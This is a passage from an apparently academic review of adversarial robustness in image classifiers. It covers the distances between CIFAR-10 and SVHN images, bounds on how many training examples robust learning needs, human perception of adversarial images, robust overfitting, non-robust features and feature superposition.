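SVHN gives somewhat better evidence. Randomizing its labels reduces the smallest distance between training images with different labels from 0.094 to 0.012. SVHN therefore contains nearly identical images, and apart from the ones set aside, these have the same label. Restricted ImageNet contains exact duplicates, so its smallest distance drops to zero with random labels.

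The concentration theorem of Fawzi and colleagues implies that most pictures lie close to a picture of something else. Searching a dataset is unlikely to refute this, because the nearby picture only has to be one that their generator could produce, even if nobody has ever photographed it. Testing whether pictures within the radius really show something else requires making them and asking people what they see.

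### Learning the distances from examples

Even if the full classes are separated, a learner can only measure distances to the training pictures, and a new picture of a cat is some distance from every cat in the training set. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from a test picture to the nearest training picture with a different label is 0.479. With random labels, it is 0.475. Random labelling gives most training pictures of the test picture's own class a different label from it, so the second average would be much lower if those pictures were usually much closer than pictures of other classes. The argument above guarantees robustness at 8/255 only if the nearest training picture of the right class is closer than all pictures of other classes by 0.063, which can be true of only a small share of test pictures.

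Prach and Lampert's nearest-neighbour theorem guarantees that more data would eventually solve this if some classifier is robust at radius $\delta$. They prove it by dividing the space of possible pictures into boxes with sides of length $\delta$. For $\delta = 8/255$, each of the 3,072 values has 32 intervals, so there are $N = 32^{3072}$ boxes. A test picture that shares its box with a training picture is at most $\delta$ away from it. The two must belong to the same class, because pictures of different classes are at least $2\delta$ apart. After a change of up to $\delta/2$, the test picture is still at most $1.5\delta$ from that training picture and at least $1.5\delta$ from every picture of another class.

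The remaining risk is that the box contains no training picture. For a box with probability $p$, the chance that the test picture falls into it and all $n$ training pictures miss it is at most $p\,e^{-np}$, which is never more than $1/(en)$. Over all boxes this adds up to at most $N/(en)$. With $n = 37N$, it is just under 1%, so the nearest-neighbour classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 99% with

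$$37 \times 32^{3072} \approx 10^{4625}$$

examples. The guarantee holds only at half the margin, 4/255.

This upper bound is very loose, because almost all the boxes contain only coloured noise, yet the calculation allows for photographs in all of them. If the full classes were as far apart as the CIFAR-10 training pictures, we could set $\delta = 0.106$, and about $4 \times 10^{3073}$ examples would guarantee robustness even at 8/255. If a network of realistic size can do the task, the upper bound of Bubeck and colleagues for a learner with unlimited computing time is far lower, at a few billion examples times a factor for the target error.

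Prach and Lampert also made a more realistic estimate for nearest neighbours. They measured how the Euclidean distance from a test picture to the nearest training picture shrinks as CIFAR-10 training sets grow, and found that it shrinks as if the pictures had about 28 dimensions. At that rate, doubling the dataset shortens the distance by only about 2.4%, and halving the distance takes $2^{28}$, or about 270 million, times as many pictures. They estimate that bringing the nearest neighbour to a distance of about 1 would take at least $10^{31}$ training pictures. This estimate extrapolates a long way from small datasets. It also applies only to methods that compare raw pixels, for which a cat and the same cat moved slightly to the left can be far apart.

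### Which explanations the measurements weaken

The measurements are evidence against the explanation that adversarial examples occur because no robust classifier exists, at least for these datasets at the usual perturbation radii. The evidence is modest for CIFAR-10, since the same images with arbitrary labels would also have passed the test. A stronger reason to doubt this explanation is still that people seem to classify photographs robustly.

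The other four possibilities are unaffected, because each assumes that a robust classifier exists and therefore that the classes are almost entirely separated. The provably hard tasks also have well-separated classes, as do the hypercube tasks with arbitrary labels, where the obstacle is a shortage of examples.

The measurements also don't show that a robust classifier can be efficient. For new pictures, $g$ needs the full classes, which nobody could store or search if their shortest description is a list of their pictures. The networks with access to the test set were efficient, but they only had to be robust on pictures they had already seen. That result is compatible with Li and colleagues' conjecture that robust accuracy on new pictures requires much larger networks.

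## What human vision shows about robust classification

Researchers usually believe that robust image classifiers exist because human vision seems to be one. People label photographs accurately at a glance, and a faint change to a picture does not alter what they see in it. If this is right, some classifier is both robust and efficient to run. Prach and Lampert treat the human visual system as proof that robust classifiers exist for many tasks. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, compare this with the argument, made before any program could recognize objects, that such a program was possible because the brain can do it.

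The argument requires people to classify an image correctly under every change within the perturbation radius. Nobody can test this directly, because strong attacks need gradients, which nobody can compute for a brain. Experimenters therefore attack a network and show people the altered images. A better attack on people might always exist, so these experiments can only overestimate human robust accuracy.

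### Attacks made with ordinary networks

Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They gave each network an initial layer that blurs the picture as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. Each of 38 participants saw a picture for about 63 milliseconds, then high-contrast random patterns for 200 milliseconds to limit further processing, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32/255, which is four times the usual CIFAR-10 radius and large enough to notice.

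The control pictures had the attack pattern added upside down, so they contained the same amount of noise, but it no longer matched what was in the picture. Of the 35 participants who sorted cats and dogs, 29 did worse on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones, and 22 did worse on attacked pictures than on the controls. In another test, neither available answer was right. Participants might have to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog after the attack had pushed the picture towards "dog". They chose the class the attack targeted more often than chance, so the attack does more than make pictures harder to see.

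Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, describe an experiment with the same design and the same numbers of participants. They report about 4 to 9 percentage points more errors on the attacked pictures than on the controls. When other participants could look at the cats and dogs for as long as they liked, they still got 13.5% of the attacked pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that changes this large may simply hide important parts of the picture.

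They then tried changes of 2/255 to 16/255, again with no time limit. Participants compared two altered copies of one photograph and picked the one that looked more like a cat, for example, even if the photograph showed an omelette. In the strictest version, which had 389 participants, the attack had pushed one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants were sometimes asked for the more cat-like copy and sometimes for the more truck-like one, so a general preference for the clearer copy could not produce the effect. With changes of only 2/255, people chose the copy that the attack favoured 52% of the time. A network that was not used to make the pictures chose that copy 85.3% of the time.

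The 52% is statistically reliable, but it measures a slight preference rather than classification errors. When participants had to say what a single picture showed, they made relatively few mistakes even at 16/255. People with enough time therefore mostly resist attacks made with ordinary networks. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. The brain has many feedback connections, which the attacked networks lack, and these may make people more robust. Or people may be highly vulnerable to changes that attacks on such networks don't produce.

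Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can often guess which label a network will give to an adversarial image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that this agreement dropped to near chance once they controlled for factors such as the choice of images and the answer options. Neither result bears much on human robustness, because guessing a network's label is different from seeing the wrong object.

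### Attacks made with robust networks

Attacks on adversarially trained networks affect people far more than attacks on ordinary networks do. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed 119 online participants each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked which of nine kinds of animal it showed. The attacks could change a picture by a Euclidean distance of up to 30. Attacks on a network with ordinary training hardly changed people's answers. When the network had been adversarially trained at a radius of 3, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original picture. When the attack aimed for a class chosen in advance, people reported that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

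A length of 30 is large by benchmark standards. These pictures have 150,528 values, so a change of that length, spread evenly, shifts each value by about 20/255, while a change of at most 8/255 per value has a length of at most about 12. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work by Tramèr and colleagues showing that above a length of about 20, an attacker can fool people just by pasting in another object. Still, Gaziv and colleagues found that blending in a photograph of the target class had no effect at any length up to 30, so the attacks on robust networks were much more efficient than blending.

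They also tested a second network of the same kind, trained from a different random start. The changes had to be about twice as large for people to make as many errors as this network. If that factor measures human robustness, people are only modestly more robust than an adversarially trained network. The factor may even overstate their robustness, since an attack should transfer more easily to a near copy of its target than to a brain.

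It is less clear whether the participants were wrong, because the true label of a photograph is, in practice, what people see. If a picture of a dog has changed so much that everyone now sees a bird, "bird" may be the correct answer. Elsayed and colleagues foresaw this problem and wrote that anyone who wants to show that an attack can fool people who have unlimited time needs a better source of true labels than people. Human robustness is therefore partly a matter of definition, but experiments can establish how often a change within the radius makes a picture show something else.

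### Attacked pictures that no longer show their class

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked CIFAR-10 pictures with pixel changes of up to 8/255 and counted the "invalid" ones, which no longer show their original class to a human observer. Their best network classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly under AutoAttack and failed on the other 2,629. It got about 630 of those wrong even without an attack, since its clean accuracy was 93.68%.

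Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 pictures. All four chose among the ten classes and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures, and each person's accuracy was at least 21% lower.

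Some correct answers are lucky guesses, so Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid only if at least two of the four raters labeled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 1,902 valid pictures and 727 invalid ones, with the invalid pictures making up 7.3% of the whole test set. On 39% of the invalid pictures, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, and many of these pictures clearly seem to show an object of the wrong class. The others show no clear object.

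To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label the 7,371 pictures that the network got right. The average person labelled about 1,675 of the other 2,629 correctly, or 64%, which gives

$$\frac{7{,}371 + 1{,}675}{10{,}000} \approx 90.46\%.$$

The table gives the same calculation for GPT-4 and for the test set without the invalid pictures. The raters' counts are calculated from the published percentages.

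| Correct answers counted | All 10,000 pictures | The 9,273 valid pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 7,371 (73.71%) | 7,371 (79.49%) |
| Network plus GPT-4 on the rest | 8,531 (85.31%) | |
| Network plus the average person on the rest | 9,046 (90.46%) | about 8,945 (96.46%) |

On the 727 invalid pictures, the average person was therefore right about 100 times, or 14%, where guessing would give 10%.

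The 90.46% estimate assumes that people would correctly classify the other 7,371 pictures, which the raters did not label. If people got 2% of those wrong, the figure would fall to 89%. More importantly, the attack targeted the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues say the figure does not represent how people would do under an attack aimed at them. Such an attack would look for the most misleading change to each of the 10,000 pictures, including those on which AutoAttack failed, so human robust accuracy could be well below 90.46%. The figure also does not show that people are more robust than the network, because the method counts every picture the network got right as correct for people too and so can't give them a lower score.

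Some of the errors were unrelated to the attack. If the drop of 25% is in percentage points, the raters got about 89% of the unaltered pictures right, so roughly 300 of their 950 errors would probably have happened without it. The sample was also very small, with three raters who all worked on the project. The 90.46% agrees with the same paper's scaling law, which levels off near 90%, but it is best treated as a rough estimate of how well people classify one network's adversarial examples.

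Some further evidence suggests that a radius of 8/255 is too large to leave every label intact. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) discusses attacks on an ensemble of networks for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Changes within 8/255 that fooled the ensemble also "not infrequently" affected what people saw.

It may still be possible to classify an invalid picture correctly. An attacked horse that looks like a deer forces an error only if a real picture of a deer is close enough to conflict with the original horse, and the distance measurements showed no such conflicts in CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A classifier might detect traces of the horse that people can't see, but human vision is no evidence that such a classifier exists, so the existence argument doesn't cover invalid pictures.

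### Sensitive neurons

Guo and colleagues attacked neurons more directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognizing objects, and fitted a network to the recordings. Over six days, they repeatedly attacked the network, showed the monkey the resulting pictures, and refitted the network to the new responses. The effect of changes of length 1 grew 2.7 times between the second day and the sixth. This suggests that adapting attacks to the participants, which nobody did in the human experiments, could matter a great deal.

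Guo and colleagues compared the sensitivity of neurons and network units by taking the largest shift in response that an attack caused and dividing it by the normal variation in response between pictures. The monkey's neural sites were about a tenth as sensitive as the units of an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than those of adversarially trained networks. The true difference from the adversarially trained networks may be larger, because the attacks on the networks used exact gradients and those on the monkey did not. On average, changes slightly longer than 2.5 were enough to make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to one from its favourite. People could hardly detect changes of length 1. They judged whether two pictures were identical correctly 51% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

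Guo and colleagues find it paradoxical that robust perception depends on such sensitive neurons. They suggest that primate perception may not be robust after all, or that the brain corrects errors across many neurons. Their results leave open error correction because each attack targeted a single site. If 1,000 neurons vote on the class, and a small change can reverse any one of them but never more than 100 at a time, the vote can be robust even though every neuron is fragile. The secret parity checks in one of the artificial tasks correct for flipped bits in a similar way.

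Whether this happens in the human brain is unknown. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) studies models fitted to brain scans and notes that the effect of targeted noise patterns on measured brain responses is unknown.

### Whether robust networks see as people do

Newer comparisons make it doubtful that adversarial training is already close to finding the human classifier, even though attacks on adversarially trained networks also change what people see. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained ImageNet networks with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. The networks were highly consistent with one another but had little in common with the recordings.

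In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two adversarially trained networks classified differently, for example one as "lion" and the other as "race car". Sixty participants then chose between the two classes. Each of the four networks in the study matched a participant's answer about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority answer of the other participants matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

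The networks' average score had to be about 50%, because the two networks always disagree and there are only two possible answers, so exactly one of them matches each participant. The result does show that none of the four is much closer to people than the others. Reznik and colleagues also made a more informative comparison, using 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures. These networks agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. People therefore seem to use a different classifier from the ones that adversarial training finds, but the experiment didn't measure whether theirs is more robust.

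### From existence to learning

Human vision is still evidence against the explanation that no robust classifier exists, because people correctly label images after changes that make ordinary networks fail almost completely. It is weaker evidence that a classifier could reach the high robust accuracy researchers hope for at a perturbation radius of 8/255. Some images become invalid at that radius, and nobody knows how well people would withstand an attack designed to fool them.

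Human vision also counts against the explanation that robust classifiers exist but none is efficient to run, since people recognize a picture in well under a second. However, this speed only shows that the task is efficient for a brain, which may be able to compute far more than the networks people train today. Human vision is therefore compatible with the conjecture of Li and colleagues that practical networks are too small to be robust.

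An efficient robust classifier can exist without being efficiently learnable. In the artificial tasks with a secret key, an onlooker who watched a keyholder at work could rightly conclude that such a classifier exists, but would still have no efficient way to learn it from labelled examples. A shortage of data can also prevent someone from learning a robust classifier that exists. Prach and Lampert's hypercube tasks are a counterexample to the claim, which they call "tempting to assume", that robust classifiers can be learned if they exist and ordinary learning works well.

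For human vision, evolution and experience may have supplied the key. Veerabadran and colleagues list four differences that could explain why people are more robust than networks:

- People learn from much richer input than a collection of photographs.
- They use their eyes for many purposes besides naming things.
- Typical networks represent the three-dimensional structure of a scene only implicitly, if at all.
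- The visual cortex is full of feedback connections, which common networks lack.

Studies have found that networks became more robust when researchers reduced each of these differences between human and machine vision, for example by training on more data or on several tasks at once. A child who walks around a dog sees it with two eyes and from many sides, and can tell that it is the same dog throughout. A dataset might contain one photograph of that dog, labelled "dog". If the child's experience contains information that labelled photographs lack, people could be robust even though no learner could become robust from the photographs alone, however much computing time it had.

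An optimist can reply that evolution and childhood learning are also limited searches. Suppose, very generously, that $10^{20}$ animals with eyes had been born every year for 500 million years, and that each tested one classifier. Those $5 \times 10^{28}$ tests would almost certainly not have found a 128-bit key by blind trial and error, because such a key has about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possible values. So if human vision is robust, a limited search has found a robust classifier, which suggests that the natural classification problem has some structure that a search can exploit.

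Human vision is a good argument against the view that no efficient method can find a robust classifier, whatever information it uses. It is a much weaker argument that someone could find one from labelled photographs with a feasible amount of computation. Evolution's search was finite, but it may have taken far more computation than any training run, and it did not have to rely on labelled photographs.

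The reply also assumes that evolution had to search for a classifier that fitted classes fixed in advance. In the keyed tasks, whoever holds the key never has to search for it, because they choose it first and then use it to generate the labels. Something similar may have happened with photographs, because people named the kinds of things they could already tell apart. If human vision helped to define the classes, it is less surprising that it recognizes them robustly, and its success reveals less about how hard the search would be for anyone else. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because our ancestors had to recognize predators whether or not predators were easy to recognize.

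## Experiments on robust generalization and the features networks use

If a robust classifier exists, something prevents networks from learning it from labelled photographs. Researchers can look for the cause directly in training experiments by changing the number of photographs, the amount of computation or the network while keeping the rest fixed.

### More pictures or more computation

Prach and Lampert ran such experiments with networks whose robustness can be proved. Each layer is designed so that moving the network's input by a Euclidean distance $t$ moves the list of class scores by at most $t$. The difference between any two scores can then change by at most $\sqrt{2}\,t$. If the correct class leads every other class by more than $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$, no change of length $\varepsilon$ can alter the predicted label. The share of test pictures with such a lead is the certified robust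 accuracy. Prach and Lampert used $\varepsilon = 36/255$, or about 0.14, so the required lead is 0.2. An attacker limited to changes of this length is much weaker than the usual one for CIFAR-10, who can change each value by up to 8/255, for a Euclidean length of up to 1.74.

The networks were trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. Training on $1/k$ as many images used $k$ times as many passes through them, which kept the computation the same. Each doubling of the data raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Extra passes through a fixed set of images helped much less, and the gains shrank as the number of passes grew.

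Prach and Lampert suggest why each doubling of the training set might add the same amount of accuracy. Suppose the prediction for a test picture depends on only a few training pictures, such as the most similar ones. The chance that the $k$-th training picture is among them is proportional to $1/k$, and the sum of $1/k$ from $k = n$ to $2n$ is about $\ln 2$ for any $n$. The gains must eventually shrink because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and on MNIST the curve did flatten near the top.

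With all 50,000 training images, certified robust accuracy was 62%. At 5 points per doubling of the data, reaching 100% would take between seven and eight doublings, or about 10 million images, and more if the curve flattens. Prach and Lampert also added up to a million images from an image generator. Accuracy kept rising at first, but the gains diminished for certified networks of unchanged size. The best result they cite is 78.1%, compared with the roughly 84% that 5 points per doubling would predict. It came from a group that also added a million generated images and filtered them with a model trained on 940 million images.

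Training on generated images makes it harder to tell whether a robust classifier is difficult to learn because data is scarce or because the search for it is hard. If the generator was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, its images add no information about photographs beyond what that set contains. If they still improve robustness, the original images held more information than the robust learner had extracted, and the computation used for the generator helped extract it. If the generator or the filter applied to its images was trained on other images, the generated images also bring in new information.

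The subset experiments avoid this problem, and they support the explanation that networks have too little data. But accuracy grows differently than on the hypercube tasks, where labels are arbitrary and a learner can only memorize corners. With 4.2 million corners, robust accuracy stays within 5 points of guessing until the learner has about 400,000 examples, then reaches 98% after the number of examples doubles five more times. On CIFAR-10 the rise is more gradual, and accuracy is far above guessing after training on a tiny fraction of all possible pictures. Networks must therefore be learning some robust patterns that carry over to new photographs, so at least part of robust image classification is tractable.

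### Robust on the training pictures only

The robust generalization gap is the difference between robust accuracy on the training set and on the test set. In Prach and Lampert's standard set-up, certified robust accuracy was 93% on the training set and 62% on the test set, a gap of 31 percentage points. They then trained networks specifically to fit the training set, for 3,000 passes and without the usual random crops and flips. One of these networks reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at a radius of 1, seven times the usual radius for these networks. Its accuracy on test images was much lower at every radius.

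The special layers did not cause the poor test results. Prach and Lampert built a network design that they could train for either clean accuracy or certified robustness by changing one number in the loss function. One setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy and 0% certified robust accuracy, and another gave 76.8% and 61.7%. The same design could therefore generalize well in the ordinary sense or achieve competitive certified accuracy, but no setting they tried did both.

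Adversarial training has a similar problem, which Rice, Wong and Kolter called robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). In ordinary deep learning, it rarely hurts to keep training after the network fits its training data. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test pictures rises for a while and then falls, while on training pictures it keeps rising. On CIFAR-10 the peak came shortly after the first reduction in gradient descent's step size. The table gives robust accuracy on test pictures under PGD.

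| Dataset | Radius (maximum norm) | Best during training | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Stopping training early avoids most of this loss. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training pictures to decide when to stop, and recovered nearly all of the lost robust accuracy. Early stopping also erased the apparent advantage of newer methods. TRADES, the variant of adversarial training mentioned earlier, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which came from a network saved before the end of training. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same network design and against the same attack. The apparent advantage of TRADES came largely from when training was stopped, so a higher robust accuracy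 is weak evidence for the "no one has found the right method" explanation unless the comparison controls for such details.

Rice and colleagues then tried the standard remedies for overfitting on a smaller network, including penalising large weights, blanking out part of each picture and blending pictures together. None did clearly better than early stopping, which gave a robust accuracy of about 53%. Only adding data did, raising robust accuracy to 59.8% when they combined early stopping with 500,000 extra pictures labelled by an ordinary classifier. No person had to label these pictures, so training had evidently been short of pictures rather than labels.

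Prach and Lampert's later experiments show that robust overfitting can't be explained entirely by networks learning to defeat the particular attack they face in training. A network could do that without becoming robust even on its training pictures, but their networks were provably robust on those pictures and still failed on new ones.

### What robust fitting rules out

Gradient descent finds networks that are robust on the 50,000 training pictures, so optimization on the training set is evidently not the obstacle. This is consistent with the hardness account, which concerns the search for a classifier that is robust on new pictures. Robustness on the training examples alone is just as easy to achieve on the provably hard tasks.

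On the hypercube task with pseudorandom labels, a program can be robust on the training set just by memorizing the corners it has seen. Memorization also works on the hidden-direction task of Bubeck and colleagues, because random points in thousands of dimensions are far apart. We would therefore expect networks to be robust on the training set and fragile elsewhere whether the cause is computational hardness or a shortage of data.

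The hard part of those tasks is finding a classifier that fits the training examples robustly and is simple enough to generalize to new ones. We can calculate how simple is enough by counting candidate classifiers, as Bubeck and colleagues did for their upper bound. If a classifier with a description of about 3,600 bits were robust on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, it would almost certainly have a robust accuracy of at least 95% on new ones. The networks in these experiments have descriptions of many millions of bits, so the argument gives no guarantee for them.

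Nobody knows how short a description of a robust image classifier can be. It seems unlikely that 3,600 bits, less than half a kilobyte, would be enough. If the shortest description is much longer, this argument doesn't show that 50,000 pictures are enough to identify the classifier, and there may be too few. But ordinary networks have very long descriptions and still classify new photographs well, so a long description doesn't prove that there are too few pictures.

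Robust fitting counts against the idea that gradient descent gets stuck before it fits the training images. It does not contradict Li and colleagues' conjecture about network size, which concerns new images. Prach and Lampert expect larger networks to help once there is far more data, but they do not consider size the current bottleneck.

### Faint patterns that predict the class

Prach and Lampert also searched CIFAR-10 for something like the faint extra coordinate in the provably hard tasks. They used principal components, which are perpendicular directions in the space of pixel values, ordered so that the first few capture as much of the variation between pictures as possible. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 components, as many as each picture has pixel values. Prach and Lampert removed some components from every training and test picture and trained new networks on the rest.

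| Components kept | Share of the variance | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Certified robust accuracy, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| all | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Removing the first 512 components leaves only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network still classified 85% of the test pictures correctly. With only the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance, accuracy was still 39%. Robust training on components 513 to 3,072 failed even on the training pictures, where certified robust accuracy was 9%, about the same as guessing.

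To imitate their hypercube task more closely, Prach and Lampert kept the 16 strongest components and the faint ones, leaving out the 496 in between. Ordinary training then reached 86%, but robust training only 35%. The strong components let a network fit its training pictures but don't help it much with new ones, while the faint components carry over to new pictures but are of little use to a robust classifier. Prach and Lampert take this as a sign that CIFAR-10 shares some characteristics with the hypercube task.

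The resemblance is only partial. In the hypercube task, the strong coordinates determine the label, so a robust classifier exists. It is not known whether the 16 strongest components of a photograph also determine its class. Those 16 numbers may not contain enough information to tell whether the picture shows a cat or a dog. If they don't, the low figure of 35% reflects the missing information, and neither more pictures nor a better search would raise it much.

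The faint components of CIFAR-10 are also much larger, relative to the attacker's budget, than the faint coordinate of the hard tasks. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about a quarter of the brightness range, so components 513 to 3,072 together have a typical length of about 2. An attacker with a budget of 0.14 can't erase them. But that length is spread over 2,560 components, each with a typical size of about 0.04, so the attacker can easily reverse any single one. A classifier that relies on a few of them is therefore fragile. Their small variance alone doesn't determine whether a classifier could combine all of them robustly.

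The most important difference between the provably hard tasks and CIFAR-10 is the effect of removing the faint components. On the hard tasks, efficient learners can then do no better than guess. On CIFAR-10, removing components 513 to 3,072 lowers an ordinary network's clean accuracy only from 94% to 91%, so photographs contain many other easily learned patterns. Some of those must be fragile too, because certified robust accuracy on the same pictures is only 61%. A pattern can be faint even among the high-variance components, because a component's variance measures how much pictures differ along it overall, and a network may be using only small differences.

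### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define fragile patterns more generally. They call any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number a feature, and scale it to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes with labels $y = -1$ and $y = 1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change $\delta$:

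$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. The extra coordinate in the hard tasks is an extreme example. After scaling, it is −1 for one class and 1 for the other, so its average agreement with the label is 1. An attacker who can move the unscaled coordinate from one value to the other can reduce that agreement to −1.

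Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks are easy to fool because ordinary training uses every pattern that helps to predict the label, whether or not it is robust. Some of their evidence comes from training on pictures whose labels look wrong. For each picture in the CIFAR-10 training set, they chose a new class, used an attack on an ordinary network to make a small change that pushed the picture towards that class, and gave the picture the new label. A picture that plainly shows a dog might then be labelled "cat", though only a change that people can hardly see connects it with cats.

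A new network trained on these pictures classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly when the new classes were random, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. The accuracy on Restricted ImageNet was 87.9%. Changes that fool one network therefore contain patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs.

The version with random classes has a possible flaw, because the attack might also slightly strengthen visible features of the new class. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Goh showing that this leakage accounts for a small amount of the accuracy. Their other version rules out this explanation by assigning the new classes by a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog received the label "cat". The visible features of dogs then predict "cat" throughout the training set, and a network that relied on them would misclassify real dogs. Test accuracy was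 still 43.7%, more than four times chance, so the fragile patterns had evidently outweighed strong visible ones that predicted the wrong class.

The same experiment would succeed on a provably hard task. If the attacker switches the cue in every example and relabels the example to match, a learner still learns to predict the label from the cue, and this rule is correct on every unaltered test example. Non-robust features are therefore compatible with the hardness account, and even part of it. Like the theorems about gradient descent, they explain why ordinary training produces a fragile classifier, but not why adversarial training fails to find a much better one.

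A second dataset by Ilyas and colleagues comes closer to testing this. They started from an adversarially trained network and rebuilt every training picture to keep only what the network used. For each picture $x$, they took an unrelated picture and altered it by gradient descent until the network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to $x$. Any fragile pattern left over from the unrelated picture has no connection with $x$'s label. A network trained on the rebuilt pictures without any attacks had good clean accuracy and substantial robust accuracy on the original test set. When they rebuilt the pictures with an ordinary network instead, a network trained on them had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

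On a provably hard task this procedure should fail, because without the cue an efficient learner can only guess. Its success on CIFAR-10 shows that, once the fragile patterns are removed, ordinary training easily learns the robust patterns that an adversarially trained network uses. However, adversarial training had already found those patterns, so we knew an efficient method could find them. The hardness account concerns any further patterns that a much more robust classifier would use, and the rebuilt pictures don't contain those.

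Ilyas and colleagues found that ordinary training gives robust networks on suitable data, and concluded that fragility does not come from a particular training method. This is some evidence against blaming the training method alone. They also noted that non-robust features don't force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They described data on which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

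Not all adversarial examples depend on such features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. If another training run can remove these bugs, computational hardness explains them poorly.

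### Features that share dimensions

More recent work attributes the weakness to how the network represents features. Suppose a layer has two units and must represent four features. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, but four directions cannot all be perpendicular, so reading off one feature picks up some of the others. Researchers call representing more features than there are units superposition. The interference usually does little harm when only a few features are present at a time, but an attacker can activate many at once.

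*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a small task. Each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network must compress the list into a layer with fewer units than classes. With four classes and two units, it might assign opposite directions to classes 1 and 3, and likewise to classes 2 and 4. Its score for class 1 is then the evidence for class 1 minus the evidence for class 3, and its score for class 2 is the evidence for class 2 minus the evidence for class 4.

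| | Evidence for classes 1, 2, 3, 4 | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50, 0.45, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1 | 1 |
| Attacked | 0.48, 0.47, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 2 | 1 |

The attacker changes each number by 0.02. Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the changes to classes 3 and 4, which should be irrelevant, are enough to change the network's answer. With four units, the network could give each class its own direction. Then any change that altered the network's answer would also alter the correct answer.

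Stevinson and colleagues derived the most effective way to push an input from class $j$ to class $k$ in such networks. It changes the evidence for each class $i$ in proportion to $v_i \cdot (v_k - v_j)$, where $v_i$ is the direction for class $i$. The cosine similarity between the predicted changes and the attacks PGD found was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the layer had as many units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

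The same set-up suggests why a change made for one network often fools another. When the classes occurred independently, training runs arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks carried over between networks. When the classes were strongly correlated, nearly every run produced the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks carried over.

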